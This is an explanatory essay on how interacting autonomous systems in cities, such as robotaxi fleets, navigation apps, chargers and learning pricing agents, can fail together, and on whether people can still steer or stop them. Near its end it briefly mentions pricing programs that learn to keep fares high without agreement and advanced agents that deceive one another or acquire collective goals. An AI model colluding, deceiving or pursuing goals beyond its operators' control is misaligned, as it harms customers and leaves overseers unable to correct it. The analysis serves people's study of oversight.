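# Unpredictable emergent behaviour of interacting autonomous AI systems in cities, and the case for controllability

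## What acts autonomously in a city, and what emergence and control mean

A modern city contains many machines and programs that act on their surroundings without a person approving each action. Driverless taxis carry passengers, navigation apps spread drivers over the street network, traffic signals set their own timing, and software adjusts fares or decides when a parked car charges. Engineers mostly design and test these autonomous systems one at a time, but in a city the systems run side by side, and each one changes the conditions that the others respond to. Together they may behave in ways that none of their makers intended, and people may then find them hard to correct or stop.

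Autonomy comes in degrees, as traffic lights show. *Adaptive Cities* (Gershenson, Santi and Ratti, 2016) distinguishes lights that people set by hand, lights that adjust their own phases while a person supervises and can override them, and lights that adapt with no human intervention. Some scholars call only the last kind autonomous. *Urban Artificial Intelligence* (Cugurullo, 2020), for example, requires that humans be "out of the loop" altogether. That seems too strict, since most robotaxis now on the road have a person somewhere who can help them. Draft rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2026), written in January, are more practical. They define a vehicle as being in autonomous mode when technology does the driving, "with or without a natural person actively supervising". A useful test is whether the system can act without a person approving each action.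 By that test, a robotaxi with a helper on call is autonomous, but a drone that a pilot flies by hand is not.

### The systems and their scale

Robotaxis are the easiest autonomous systems in a city to count. Alphabet's Waymo leads the field in the United States. In November 2026 it recalled 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Its cars operate in 15 US cities (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County*). They give more than 500,000 paid rides a week, up from about 50,000 in May 2024 (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, citing TechCrunch).

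Bloomberg estimated that in September more than 1,200 Waymo cars were around San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). The San Francisco service area covered over 860 square kilometres, so on average there were only one or two Waymo cars per square kilometre. Cars of one fleet meet in large numbers only where something gathers them, such as a depot or the end of a concert.

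This may change soon. Waymo wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to unnamed people quoted by Semafor and cited in Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. The first target looks hard to reach, since the November recall covered 4,488 cars. Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese search company Baidu, had a presence in 30 cities by October 2026 and drove about 34 million kilometres autonomously in the third quarter, according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, a Chinese news report on the company's results. The 30 cities include some where Baidu is only testing, such as London, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Waymo's 15.

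Delivery machines are smaller and lighter. In July, Pichai (2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*) told investors that Wing, Alphabet's drone company, had passed one million home deliveries. That total covers the whole life of the service, so it gives little idea of how many drones fly over a suburb at once. Starship Technologies runs small wheeled robots that carry food and parcels along pavements.

Other urban systems have no vehicle of their own, and public counts of them are scarcer:

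- Navigation services such as Google Maps and Waze recommend routes and revise them as traffic changes. The driver still turns the wheel, so the autonomy lies in the advice.
- Adaptive signals retime themselves from live measurements. Sydney's SCATS system does this with detectors at junctions. A "city brain" is software that manages traffic or other services across a whole city, and the best-known one is Alibaba's in Hangzhou.
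- Energy controllers decide when to draw power. A plain thermostat switches on the heating after the room has cooled. A smart one, in an example from Gershenson and colleagues, can start earlier because it expects a cold night. The British supplier Octopus Energy offers a tariff under which its software picks the hours when customers' cars charge.
- Pricing software changes prices with demand. Uber's app does so for rides, and the company reported $59.8 billion in quarterly gross bookings, according to InsideEVs' *Uber Wants Thousands Of Robotaxis By 2027. Waymo Is Already There*. That sum covers all of Uber's business, so it is only a loose measure of how much the software prices.
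- Language-model agents are programs, built on the models behind chatbots, that carry out tasks by operating other software. Google's Gemini Spark was available in the United States and abroad by July 2026, as Pichai told the same investors. The Gemini app as a whole had 950 million monthly users, and he gave no separate number for Spark. An agent of this kind becomes part of the city's machinery once it books rides or orders deliveries for its user.

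Some scholars anticipate an "autonomous city" in which such software governs as well as provides services. In *The governance of artificial intelligence in the "autonomous city"*, Cugurullo, Barns, Del Casino and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that a completely autonomous city may be far off.

### Where they meet

These systems rarely exchange messages, but they affect each other through things they share, such as road space. When a queue builds up, a signal lengthens its green phase. The navigation service detects the shorter delay and sends more drivers that way, which changes the queue at the signal. Gershenson and colleagues note more generally that agents acting on a city change the environment for all the other agents, so solving one problem can create the next.

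Autonomous systems also interact through their use of electricity. The Los Angeles Times reports that drivers in San Diego County complain about Waymo's cars taking up public charging stations. The same local grid powers heat pumps and home chargers, whose controllers may all respond to the same hour of cheap electricity.

The mobile network matters because a robotaxi that needs advice must reach a person through it. Crowds at a stadium load the network just when the streets outside are hardest to drive. The people who help the cars are a shared resource too. Waymo's remote staff serve many cars at once, and police officers and firefighters serve everybody. Some of the remote staff work in the Philippines, according to GSMinfo, a Ukrainian site that summarised a Fast Company investigation.

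Finally, customers in Atlanta get Waymo cars through Uber's app, and they don't know beforehand whether a robotaxi or a human driver will come. Uber's matching and pricing software therefore supplies Waymo's fleet with riders, and the number of waiting passengers Waymo's routing has to handle depends partly on Uber's fares.

### Emergence, and what "unpredictable" can mean

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a group of systems that arises from their interaction and appears in none of them alone. In a flock, for example, each bird responds to its neighbours, and together these responses produce a pattern that in turn constrains each bird. No single bird or outside source determines the flock's shape. Traffic jams form in much the same way. Emergence can be useful, and Gershenson and colleagues recommend it as a design method. Traffic lights that follow simple local rules can coordinate without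 a central plan, and in some of the studies they cite, the result is close to optimal.

People use "unpredictable" to make two different claims. One is that the designers did not expect the outcome. This depends on the designers and their tests, and a better simulation might have shown them the outcome in advance. The other is that nobody could have predicted the outcome, even with complete knowledge of every system and its circumstances. Philosophers make roughly the same distinction between weak and strong emergence.

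Gershenson and colleagues sometimes seem to hold the stronger view. They write that interactions produce new information which "cannot be found in initial or boundary conditions". This can't be literally true of programs that follow fixed rules, since the same programs with the same inputs would produce the same result every time. The defensible reading is that there may be no way to learn what the interactions lead to except by running them step by step. For a real city, no one has the full starting state or a reliable model of the people in it. An outcome can therefore be predictable in principle, yet impossible to predict in time for the people who have to make a decision.

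Many surprises are much easier to predict than that. Anyone who had compared the number of public chargers in San Diego County with the size of the arriving fleet could have foreseen some crowding. When a company calls an outcome emergent, it may mean that it did not test for the outcome or that no test could have found it. It is fair to ask which, because the two call for different remedies.

### Sorting an event

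Cities also have ordinary failures, which an argument about emergence must exclude. In a component failure, one unit does not work as designed. In a common-mode failure, many units fail at once because they share a design, supplier or connection. An interaction effect, by contrast, is an outcome caused by how systems respond to one another, even though each works as designed.

Two thought experiments will sort most events by cause. The first replays the event with one unit alone. The road, weather and signals stay the same, but an ordinary, competent road user replaces every other autonomous system. If the unit still breaks its own specification, a component has failed. The second places the other units in different cities. If they would still have failed at the same moment, the cause is something they have in common, and the failure is common-mode. If every unit passes the first test and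 the harm appears only when the units respond to each other, it is an interaction effect.

Waymo's recalls illustrate the difference between component and common-mode failures. The recall documents that Rivers describes list eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, 2026, and three more on November 9, all without collision or injury. A Waymo car that enters a closed lane would do so even with no other robotaxi for miles, so each incident is a component failure. But the whole fleet runs the software involved. Rivers also mentions three Waymo cars that drove into an active construction zone on one day, which is a small common-mode failure. Nothing in either account suggests an interaction effect between autonomous systems.

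The other recall is harder to classify. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed a police officer's directions at a junction and something then briefly obstructed the officer, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. If the design required the car to act on the last signal it had detected, the car worked as designed and the collision resulted from the interaction between car and officer. If the design required the car to stay put while an officer was directing traffic, the car failed. Waymo treated it as a defect and finished updating the software on November 6. The test is therefore only as precise as the specification, and a company can turn an interaction effect into a component failure by writing a stricter specification, which is often the right repair.

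Real events can combine all of this. In the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, traffic signals went dark, and stranded robotaxis overloaded the people who assist them remotely.

### Three senses of control

In practice, controllability is people's ability to steer, stop or take over a system in time and bring it to an acceptable state. Writers in different fields use "control" for different parts of this ability.

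In mathematics, control is about whether inputs can steer a system's state. Write *x* for the state (positions of cars, lengths of queues, charge in batteries) and *u* for the inputs that someone can set (signal timings, speed limits, instructions to a fleet). The state develops as *x*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *u*ₜ), and the system is controllable if some sequence of inputs leads from any starting state to any other in finite time. A system can be controllable even if nobody knows the right sequence. Gershenson and colleagues cite the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law that a controller needs at least as many distinct responses as there are situations that call for different ones. A hundred junctions with two signal phases each already have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰, so no one can write out a response for every case in advance.

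Engineers ask whether an operator can halt the system or take it over. Robotaxis have two main provisions for this. In remote assistance, people at a distance answer a vehicle's requests for guidance without steering it directly. The minimal risk condition is the stable state, usually a stop, that an automated vehicle enters when it cannot continue its trip. Stopping is sensible for one car on a quiet street but may be the problem when several cars are in the same junction, so the definition of controllability requires an acceptable state as well as a halt. The fleet operator is the company that can route or halt all its vehicles together. Waymo used that power in November 2026 when it withdrew from freeways nationwide. This stopped the behaviour but did not correct it. Late that month, the company was still keeping its cars off freeways while it worked on a proper remedy for closed lanes.

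Control in the political sense means that the public can decide how a system is used. California's regulator barred Waymo from the state's freeways shortly before the company withdrew from freeways everywhere. Rules adopted in 2026 also let the regulator limit a fleet's size, location and speed, and the weather in which it may drive, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Under the same rules, automated vehicles must leave a declared emergency zone and stay out for the duration, as Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs* reports. Such an order works only if the operator is technically able to clear the cars. These powers belong to the state, so a city can have almost no control over a fleet even when it is under firm engineering control. Some San Diego officials have asked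 California for more say over where and when robotaxis run. In Texas, according to GSMinfo, Austin's officials can do little more than pass residents' complaints on to the company.

Loss of control means that people cannot correct or stop a system, or can do so only with great difficulty. The freeway episode falls well short of that. One regulator and one company ended the freeway trips within about two weeks of the November 9 incidents, although the first incident on the list dates from October 1. The case was easy in one respect, because a single company operated every car involved. When a jam arises between a navigation service, a signal system and three competing fleets, no single operator runs them all, and it isn't obvious whom an official should contact.

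Two questions therefore need evidence. The first is whether autonomous systems in cities already cause harm by interacting, beyond the harm that faulty units and shared faults explain. The second is whether people can still bring those systems to an acceptable state in time when no single company runs them all.

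## How systems that each work can fail together

Most of the ways that working systems fail together were seen before robotaxis existed. Traffic engineers found some in lines of human drivers, and others appeared in road networks, power grids and office computers. At least eight kinds of joint failure could occur among a city's autonomous systems. Testing one unit at a time tends to miss them because every unit involved can meet its own specifications, although a cascade needs a few real failures to start it.

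### Delays that add up along a line of cars

When a car slows a little, the driver or computer in the car behind responds after a delay. By then the gap has shrunk, so the second car may have to slow more than the first, and the third more than the second. A line of cars is string stable if a disturbance doesn't grow as it passes from one car to the next.

Suppose each car's dip in speed is *g* times that of the car ahead. After *n* cars the dip is *g*ⁿ times its original size, and the line is string stable if *g* is at most 1 at every braking frequency. A dip that grows by 10% per car reaches 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times its original size after ten cars. If the leader slows by 2 metres per second, the tenth follower slows by 5.2 and the twentieth by about 13.5, which is enough to stop a car travelling at 48 km/h.

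A simple model shows where the growth comes from. Each car tries to stay *h* seconds behind the one in front, so it sets its speed to the gap divided by *h*, but it acts on a gap that it measured τ seconds earlier. For a disturbance that repeats with angular frequency ω, the model gives

*g*² = 1 / (1 − 2*h*ω sin(ωτ) + *h*²ω²).

The dip can't grow if *h*ω ≥ 2 sin(ωτ), where *h* is the time gap, τ is the delay and ω is the angular frequency of the disturbance. Since sin(ωτ) is never larger than ωτ, this holds at every frequency as long as the delay is at most half the time gap (τ ≤ *h*/2). At a gap of 1.2 seconds, the limit is 0.6 seconds. With a delay of 0.74 seconds, disturbances that repeat about every six seconds grow by 10% per car.

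A test with a single follower would hardly show this, because when the leader slows by 2 metres per second, the follower slows by 2.2 and both cars keep driving. Real cars also respond to how fast the gap is closing, so their limit differs from the model's, and engineers have measured how commercial cruise control behaves on the road.

### Routes that are best for each driver

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make everybody's trip longer. In the usual textbook version, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either A or B. The road from Start to A is narrow and takes *T*/100 minutes when *T* drivers use it. The road from A to End is wide and always takes 45 minutes. The route through B has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

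Now the city opens a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. The first driver to use it takes both narrow roads and arrives after about 40 minutes. Others copy her. Once all 4,000 drivers do so, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and every trip takes 80. No driver can save time by switching back, because either old route would now take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

Whether the link slows traffic depends on the number of drivers. With 2,000 drivers, it cuts every trip from 55 minutes to 40, and it makes trips longer only when there are more than 3,000. A city that tested the link only in light traffic would see shorter trips and miss the delays it causes at busier times.

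This can happen without software, but navigation services can make it happen faster. Human drivers might take weeks to discover the link, whereas an app with live travel times could recommend it on the first morning. A service that directed all 4,000 cars could also prevent the slowdown. It would send 500 drivers over the link and split the rest evenly, for an average of 64.7 minutes, about 19 seconds better than without the link. But those 500 would arrive in 45 minutes and the other 3,500 in 67.5, so the company would knowingly be keeping most of its customers off the fastest route. If several services were competing, one that did this would mainly lose customers.

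### Loads that switch on together

Power companies can serve thousands of homes from one cable because the homes rarely draw their maximum at the same time. Suppose that each of *N* appliances has a power draw with variance σ², and that any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of the total is the sum of *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of ρσ² each:

Var(total) = *N*σ²(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

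If a city has 10,000 car chargers of 7 kW, and each runs a tenth of the time, their average total draw is 7 MW. If they run independently, the standard deviation of the total is 0.21 MW. A correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in any pair of chargers, raises the standard deviation tenfold to 2.1 MW. At a correlation of 1, the chargers are all on or all off, and when they start together they add 70 MW at once.

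A cheap overnight tariff can make chargers start together if every controller waits for the same minute (a random delay before each start would lower ρ). This case doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of failure, but it is better called an interaction effect than a common-mode failure. It resembles a common-mode failure because chargers in different cities would still start together, since they follow the same tariff. But starting on time is not a fault in any of them, and the harm occurs only where they share a cable or a transformer.

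Machines can also synchronise without a common clock. Internet routers send each other updates at intervals. A router processing a neighbour's update may not restart its own timer until it has finished, so two routers whose updates once coincide tend to stay synchronised. According to *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026), a paper on overload in distributed computing, Floyd and Jacobson modelled this process with Markov chains (models in which a system moves at random between states) and found that the exchange of messages can synchronise the routers and overload the network.

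### Too many calls for too few helpers

A company can let a few dozen people assist a large fleet as long as the cars rarely need help at the same time. Suppose 40 people each answer two requests a minute, for a total of 80. If 120 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by 40 a minute, and after 15 minutes 600 requests are waiting. The last of them waits 600/80 = 7.5 minutes.

The size of the fleet limits how long the queue can get, because a car that is already waiting sends no further requests. Suppose the fleet has 1,200 cars, each of which needs help once every ten minutes while it is moving. At first they send 120 requests a minute, but when *Q* cars are waiting, the rate falls to 0.1(1,200 − *Q*). When *Q* reaches 400, the rate equals the 80 requests a minute that the staff can clear, so the queue levels off at 400 cars and the wait at five minutes.

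But stopped cars also block others. Suppose that every ten stopped cars cause one extra request a minute from cars stuck behind them. The total is then 0.1(1,200 − *Q*) + 0.1*Q* = 120 requests a minute, however long the queue is, so the queue does not level off until almost no cars are left moving.

More worryingly, the queue can keep growing after the original trouble ends. Suppose the traffic lights come back on and each moving car needs help only once every twenty minutes. Requests now arrive at 0.05(1,200 − *Q*) + 0.1*Q* = 60 + 0.05*Q* a minute, which exceeds 80 only if more than 400 cars are standing. If the lights return after eight minutes, 320 cars are waiting and the queue clears by itself, but if they return after fifteen minutes, 600 are waiting and it keeps growing.

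Computer scientists call such a state a metastable failure. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* attributes the idea to Bronson and colleagues, who described it informally as a degraded mode of operation that sustains itself. No component is permanently broken, and feedback between correct components keeps the overload going. The paper adds that these failures arise when engineers combine systems that would each return to a good state on their own. In the robotaxi example, the help queue on its own recovers once requests fall, and a street on its own recovers once the stopped car leaves, but the two together may not recover.

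Brooker (2019), an engineer who writes about large computer systems, describes the same weakness in cloud computing. Controllers that suddenly face thousands of times their usual traffic are a common cause of long outages, and a system needs spare capacity to recover, beyond what it needs to run. Companies seldom use that spare capacity, so cutting it is an obvious way to save money, as is cutting remote staff who have little to do on an ordinary day. The San Francisco blackout of December 2025 overloaded Waymo's remote staff.

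### Deadlock, and conventions that clash

Four cars reach an all-way stop at the same moment. Each must yield to the car on its right, so none may go. *Asynchronous Networks* (2017), a mathematical paper on systems whose parts sometimes stop and wait for each other, uses this as an example of total deadlock and notes that no easy change to the logic resolves it.

Deadlock is a state in which nobody can proceed because all are in a circular wait for resources, in the definition that *The Singularity Theory of Concurrent Programs* (2025) gives for software. On a street the resource is space. Computer scientists usually list four conditions that must hold together:

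- Only one car fits into a given space.
- A car keeps the space it has while it waits for the next one.
- Nobody can take that space away from it.
- The waits form a circle.

Removing any one of these conditions prevents the deadlock. Human drivers usually break a deadlock by reversing a little or waving someone through. A robotaxi that has entered its minimal risk condition may hold its space until a person intervenes, which makes the third condition harder to remove.

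Deadlocks occur in practice even though an exact four-way tie has a probability of zero. *Asynchronous Networks* explains that drivers can judge arrival times only approximately. The same is true of sensors. If four cars arrive at random times within ten seconds, and arrivals within 0.2 seconds of each other count as a tie, the probability of a four-way tie is 4 × 0.02³ − 3 × 0.02⁴, or about 3 in 100,000. One junction might go years without such a tie, but a large fleet could meet one every few days.

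Systems can also fail to make progress while they keep moving. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes livelock, in which agents continuously react to one another without reaching a stable or productive state. This happens when two delivery robots meet on a pavement and repeatedly step to the same side. The work also describes a form of oscillation in which repairing one deadlock creates another, and repairing that one restores the first. A fleet operator could cause this by moving vehicles from one blocked street to the next, then back again. An alarm that detects only stationary vehicles would miss both problems.

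Other standoffs happen because the two sides follow different rules. On a sloping street with room for only one car at a time, fleet A's cars might let the vehicle coming uphill go first, while fleet B's cars let the nearer vehicle go first. Either rule works when both cars follow it. But when a car from fleet A meets one from fleet B, the two rules pick different cars about half the time, if which car is nearer is unrelated to which is going uphill. Then either both cars go or both wait.

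If fleet *i* has a share *s*ᵢ of the cars in a city and cars meet at random, a fraction 1 − Σ*s*ᵢ² of meetings are between different fleets. This is a half for two equal fleets and two thirds for three. With the two rules above, a quarter of all meetings in the two-fleet city would go wrong, but none would go wrong in tests that each company ran with only its own cars.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists "incompatible strategies" as a basic way for agents with the same goal to fail, and includes a driving experiment on it. A published right-of-way rule would solve the problem for cars with programmed rules. The problem is harder to solve when a program has developed its habits by practising with copies of itself, because its makers may not know which convention it has learned.

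### Cascades between networks that need each other

Mobile masts need electricity, and power stations need communications for control. If some masts fail, some power equipment may stop, which can shut down more masts. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) calculated how far such failures spread in an idealised case.

Their model has two networks with the same number of nodes. Each node in network A depends on one node in network B, and that node depends on it in turn. A node works only if its partner works and if it still has a connection to the main cluster of its own network. The cascade then runs in stages:

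1. Some nodes in A fail at random, and their partners in B stop with them.
2. The loss cuts other nodes in A off from A's main cluster, so they stop too.
3. Their partners in B stop, which cuts off further nodes in B.
4. The damage returns to A, and so on until a stage removes nothing.

The outcome depends on *p*, the share of nodes that survive the first failure, and on *k*, the average number of links per node. Let *S* be the share of nodes that still work at the end. For randomly connected networks the equations reduce to

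- one network alone: *S* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kS*))
- two dependent networks: *S* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kS*))²

The term in brackets is the probability that a node still has a link to the working core. It is squared because, in the coupled case, this must be true in both networks. A single network falls apart when *p* drops below 1/*k*, but the pair falls apart sooner, when *p* drops below 2.4554/*k*.

With four links per node, the single network keeps a connected core until 75% of its nodes have failed, but the interdependent pair collapses suddenly at about 39%. If 38% of the nodes fail at the start, about 37% of the system still works when the cascade ends. If 40% fail, the working core vanishes, whereas a single network would still have 53% of its nodes in service. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review, also describes how interdependent networks can collapse abruptly while a single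 network declines continuously.

In a network of finite size, the outcome depends on chance within a band around the threshold, and this band narrows only with the square root of the number of nodes. Just past the threshold, the cascade takes many stages to finish, which might give operators time to act, but they might equally think the failure is dying out.

A single network with a few highly connected hubs withstands random failures well. But in their model, Buldyrev and colleagues found that two such networks coupled together are more fragile than a coupled pair whose nodes all have similar numbers of links, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other.

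A real city differs from this model in ways that mostly help it. Masts have batteries, a substation can run for a while without a signal, and engineers don't connect things at random. The threshold of 2.4554/*k* is therefore not an estimate for any real grid, but two networks that are each robust alone can still be fragile when they depend on each other. A later paper with the same title, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), also covers networks that depend on each other only partially. In its example, the failure of one power station disables servers, which shuts down other stations until more than half the system has failed.

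It is debatable whether this counts as emergent. *Emergent failure in infrastructure systems*, from the National Infrastructure Commission, which advised the British government, does not count the failure of a single asset, such as a cash machine, as emergent, even if a complex chain of events in other systems caused it. By that standard, one silent mast is not an emergent failure. The sudden collapse of both networks is a better candidate, because the threshold for collapse is a property of the two networks together.

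### Programs that learn from one another

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn by trial and error at the same time in a shared environment. The usual guarantees for a single learner assume that the environment follows fixed rules. That assumption fails with several learners, because each one is part of the others' environment and changes its behaviour as it learns.

Suppose two robotaxi fleets each divide their idle cars between the north and south sides of a river. Fleet A earns most where B's cars are absent. Fleet B earns most close to A's cars, because it picks up passengers who find A too expensive. Let *x* be how far A's split leans north and *y* how far B's does, with zero meaning an even split. A's extra profit is −*xy* and B's is +*xy*. If both split evenly, neither can gain by changing its own split.

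Now each program repeatedly moves by a small step η in the direction that would have raised its own profit:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ − η*y*ₜ and *y*ₜ₊₁ = *y*ₜ + η*x*ₜ.

Squaring and adding shows that *x*² + *y*² grows by a factor of 1 + η² in every round. With η = 0.1, the distance from the even split doubles in about 140 rounds. The fleets move back and forth across the river in ever wider swings until they run out of cars to move. Each step improved things for the fleet that made it, given where the other fleet's cars were at the time. If B had kept its cars where they were, A would have settled on one bank.

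Whether the systems settle down depends on the learning rule as well as the situation, and other rules settle down in the same game. But a company chooses only its own rule, and it may not know which rule its competitor uses or when the competitor changes it.

### Two ways to classify these failures

Mechanisms like these have been hard to discuss together because each field has its own names for them. Mogul (2006), in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, tried to give computer scientists a common vocabulary. He argued that unwanted emergent behaviour will become more common as software systems grow and spread out, and he called for two taxonomies, one of the misbehaviours and one of their typical causes. The misbehaviours include thrashing, where a machine is so busy moving data that it gets little work done, and livelock. The causes include massive scale, decentralised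 control and unexpected loads.

Mogul also gives examples from outside computing. When London's Millennium Footbridge opened in 2000, pedestrians adjusted their steps to its slight sway, which made it sway more. On old Ethernet cables, a computer that had just won use of the line tended to keep it, because the standard told the losers to wait longer before each new attempt. One computer could therefore shut the others out even though all of them obeyed the standard. Rushby points out in a set of slides, *Emergent Misbehavior*, that most of Mogul's computing examples concern poor performance or unfairness rather than outright failure.

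Critics doubt that emergent misbehaviour is a real category. In *11/3 Reviews*, a student assessment for a course at Brown University, Gomez (2009) couldn't see how it differs from an ordinary design bug. He argued that someone who writes software can generally see the whole system, unlike ants or drivers. James Tavares, who took the same course, read many of the examples and thought that somebody should just fix the bug. Rushby similarly suspects that such failures are merely unexpected, though he allows that treating them as different in kind may be useful when the context is complicated enough.

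The objection is largely right for a system with one owner. If a single company ran every car in a line, growing speed dips would be its bug, and it could fix them by shortening the delay or lengthening the gap. But the objection assumes that someone can see the whole system, which isn't true in a city, where no single operator runs all the systems. The practical difference between a bug and an interaction effect may be whether anyone can fix it.

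Hammond and colleagues classify by the goals of the agents, which Mogul didn't need to consider. They distinguish three failure modes. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal, and conflict is such a failure among agents whose goals differ. Collusion is cooperation where people don't want any, as in a market. The scheme then adds seven risk factors, which can lead to these failures largely regardless of the agents' incentives:

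- information asymmetries, where some agents know things that others don't
- network effects, where a minor change to a few agents or connections alters the whole group
- selection pressures, where training or competition favours undesirable behaviour
- destabilising dynamics, where systems that adapt to one another produce feedback loops
- problems of commitment and trust
- emergent agency, where harmless parts combine into something with new goals or abilities
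- multi-agent security, meaning attacks that only groups of systems make possible.

Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that their factors may overlap and their list may be incomplete, so fitting the eight mechanisms into it takes some judgement.

| Mechanism | Closest place in the scheme of Hammond and colleagues | The least it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified delay | Destabilising dynamics | Drivers who respond late |
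| Selfish routing | Conflict | Drivers who know the travel times |
| Synchronised loads | Network effects | Timers |
| Overloaded helpers | Destabilising dynamics | Machines that call people when stuck |
| Deadlock | Miscoordination | A fixed priority rule |
| Incompatible conventions | Miscoordination | Two groups with different rules |
| Cascades | Network effects | Equipment that depends on other equipment |
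| Mutual learning | Destabilising dynamics | Programs or people that adapt |

Overloaded helpers fit the scheme worst, because it is about AI agents and the shortage is of people. Selfish routing fits well. Hammond and colleagues argue that AI agents can each be faithful to their own users and still come into conflict, and an app that finds every driver the fastest route does what its users want. Collusion matches none of the eight. In a city, it would most likely affect fares, which companies' pricing programs might learn to keep high without any agreement between the companies.

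Only mutual learning requires learning, and even then the learners could be people instead of programs. The other seven problems can arise from fixed rules, and several occur among humans without any automation. A city that reviewed only its AI models would therefore miss most of these problems, since a cheap timer in a car charger can contribute as much to an overload as a neural network can.

AI mainly changes how often and how fast the mechanisms operate. Thousands of cars running the same trained model respond more alike, and live navigation advice brings drivers to a bad equilibrium sooner. Learned conventions are also harder to inspect than written ones. Hammond and colleagues go further and warn of advanced agents that deceive each other or acquire collective goals, although they say groups of such agents are still rare outside controlled settings such as automated warehouses.

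## What theory says about predicting and steering interacting systems

A city could understand all of these mechanisms and still lack the means to correct them. Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems, has an exact test for whether a given set of inputs is enough to control a system. The test shows that a single input can't control two things separately if both respond to it in the same way. It applies only to simplified systems, but real ones have the same problem.

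### One lever, two districts

The engineer Rudolf Kalman published the test in 1963. It covers linear systems, in which every quantity changes at a rate that is a weighted sum of the quantities and the inputs:

*x*′ = *Ax* + *Bu*.

As before, *x* is the state, here a list of *n* quantities, and *u* stands for the inputs, while *x*′ lists the quantities' rates of change. The matrix *A* records how the quantities affect one another, and *B* records which of them each input acts on. The system is controllable in the mathematical sense if and only if the matrix

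[*B*, *AB*, …, *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B*]

has rank *n*. (The rank is the number of independent columns.) The columns of *B* are the directions in which the inputs push the system directly, those of *AB* the directions they reach through one link, and so on. If these directions number fewer than *n*, some combination of the quantities is out of reach.

Suppose a city offers robotaxi fleets a discount on road tolls to attract cars to two districts, north and south. It can change the discount, but it must offer the same one in both. Let *x*₁ be the discount, and let *x*₂ and *x*₃ be the numbers of extra cars in the north and the south. In suitable units,

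*x*₁′ = *u*, *x*₂′ = *x*₁ and *x*₃′ = *x*₁.

A negative discount is a surcharge and drives cars away. The columns are *B* = (1, 0, 0), *AB* = (0, 1, 1) and *A*²*B* = (0, 0, 0), so the rank is 2 and the city can't steer the districts separately. If the south starts with 50 more cars than the north, it will always have 50 more, because both districts gain and lose cars at the same rate. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2015) uses a network of the same shape, a hub with two followers, as its basic example of an uncontrollable system.

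A second input solves the problem. If the city can also order cars into or out of the south, *B* gains the column (0, 0, 1). The vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1) are linearly independent, so the rank is 3 and the city can reach every split.

Measurement can fail in the same way as control. A system is observable if someone can work out its full state from the available measurements. A city that measures only the total number of cars in the two districts can never infer the split, because moving a car from north to south leaves the total unchanged now and later. Competing fleets have little reason to publish where their cars are, so a city may lack the data it needs as well as the means of control.

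### How many levers a network needs

Kalman's test requires the strength of every link, which nobody knows for most large networks. In 2011 Liu, Slotine and Barabási, in *Controllability of complex networks*, got around this by asking whether a network is controllable for almost all strengths its links might have. They showed how to find the smallest number of "driver nodes", the nodes that need an input of their own. First choose the largest possible set of links in which no two share a start or an end. Every node that none of the chosen links points to is a driver node. (If there are none, one input is still necessary.)

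In the toll example, both links start at the discount, so only one can belong to the set, and two nodes need an input. In a chain where each node affects only the next, every link can belong to the set, and an input to the first node is enough.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to several dozen real networks. The Texas power grid, with 4,889 nodes, needed separate inputs at 32.5% of them, or about 1,590. Networks of genes that regulate one another needed inputs at about 80% of their nodes. Dense networks needed fewer drivers than sparse ones, and the drivers tended not to be the hubs. As in the example of the two districts, a hub's followers move together, so the extra inputs have to go to them.

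These percentages depend heavily on the model's assumption that a node never changes unless something else pushes it, as Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) pointed out in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*. Most real things decay or settle by themselves. If each node has its own rate of decay, a single input is enough to control almost any network, provided that the input's influence can reach every node.

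The toll example shows how this happens and why it is less useful than it sounds. Suppose the extra cars drift away at 10% an hour in the north and 11% in the south:

*x*₂′ = *x*₁ − 0.10*x*₂ and *x*₃′ = *x*₁ − 0.11*x*₃.

Now *A*²*B* = (0, −0.10, −0.11), the rank is 3, and the city can in theory reach any split with one discount. But it can only use the extra 1% that the south loses each hour. To get ten more cars into the north than into the south within an hour, it would have to keep about 1,000 extra cars in each district for that hour and then drive them out. It also could not hold that split, because when the numbers stop changing, *x*₂ = *x*₁/0.10 and *x*₃ = *x*₁/0.11, so the north always has 1.1 times as many extra cars as the south.

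Cowan and colleagues call their own conclusion about single-input control unreasonable for real networks, and they don't recommend running anything with one input. They use the conclusion to argue that engineers should ask whether a system is "almost uncontrollable", meaning controllable only with excessively large inputs. They also note that holding several quantities at chosen values takes at least as many independent inputs as quantities. That rule seems more useful for a city, since an acceptable state that lasts one minute is of little help.

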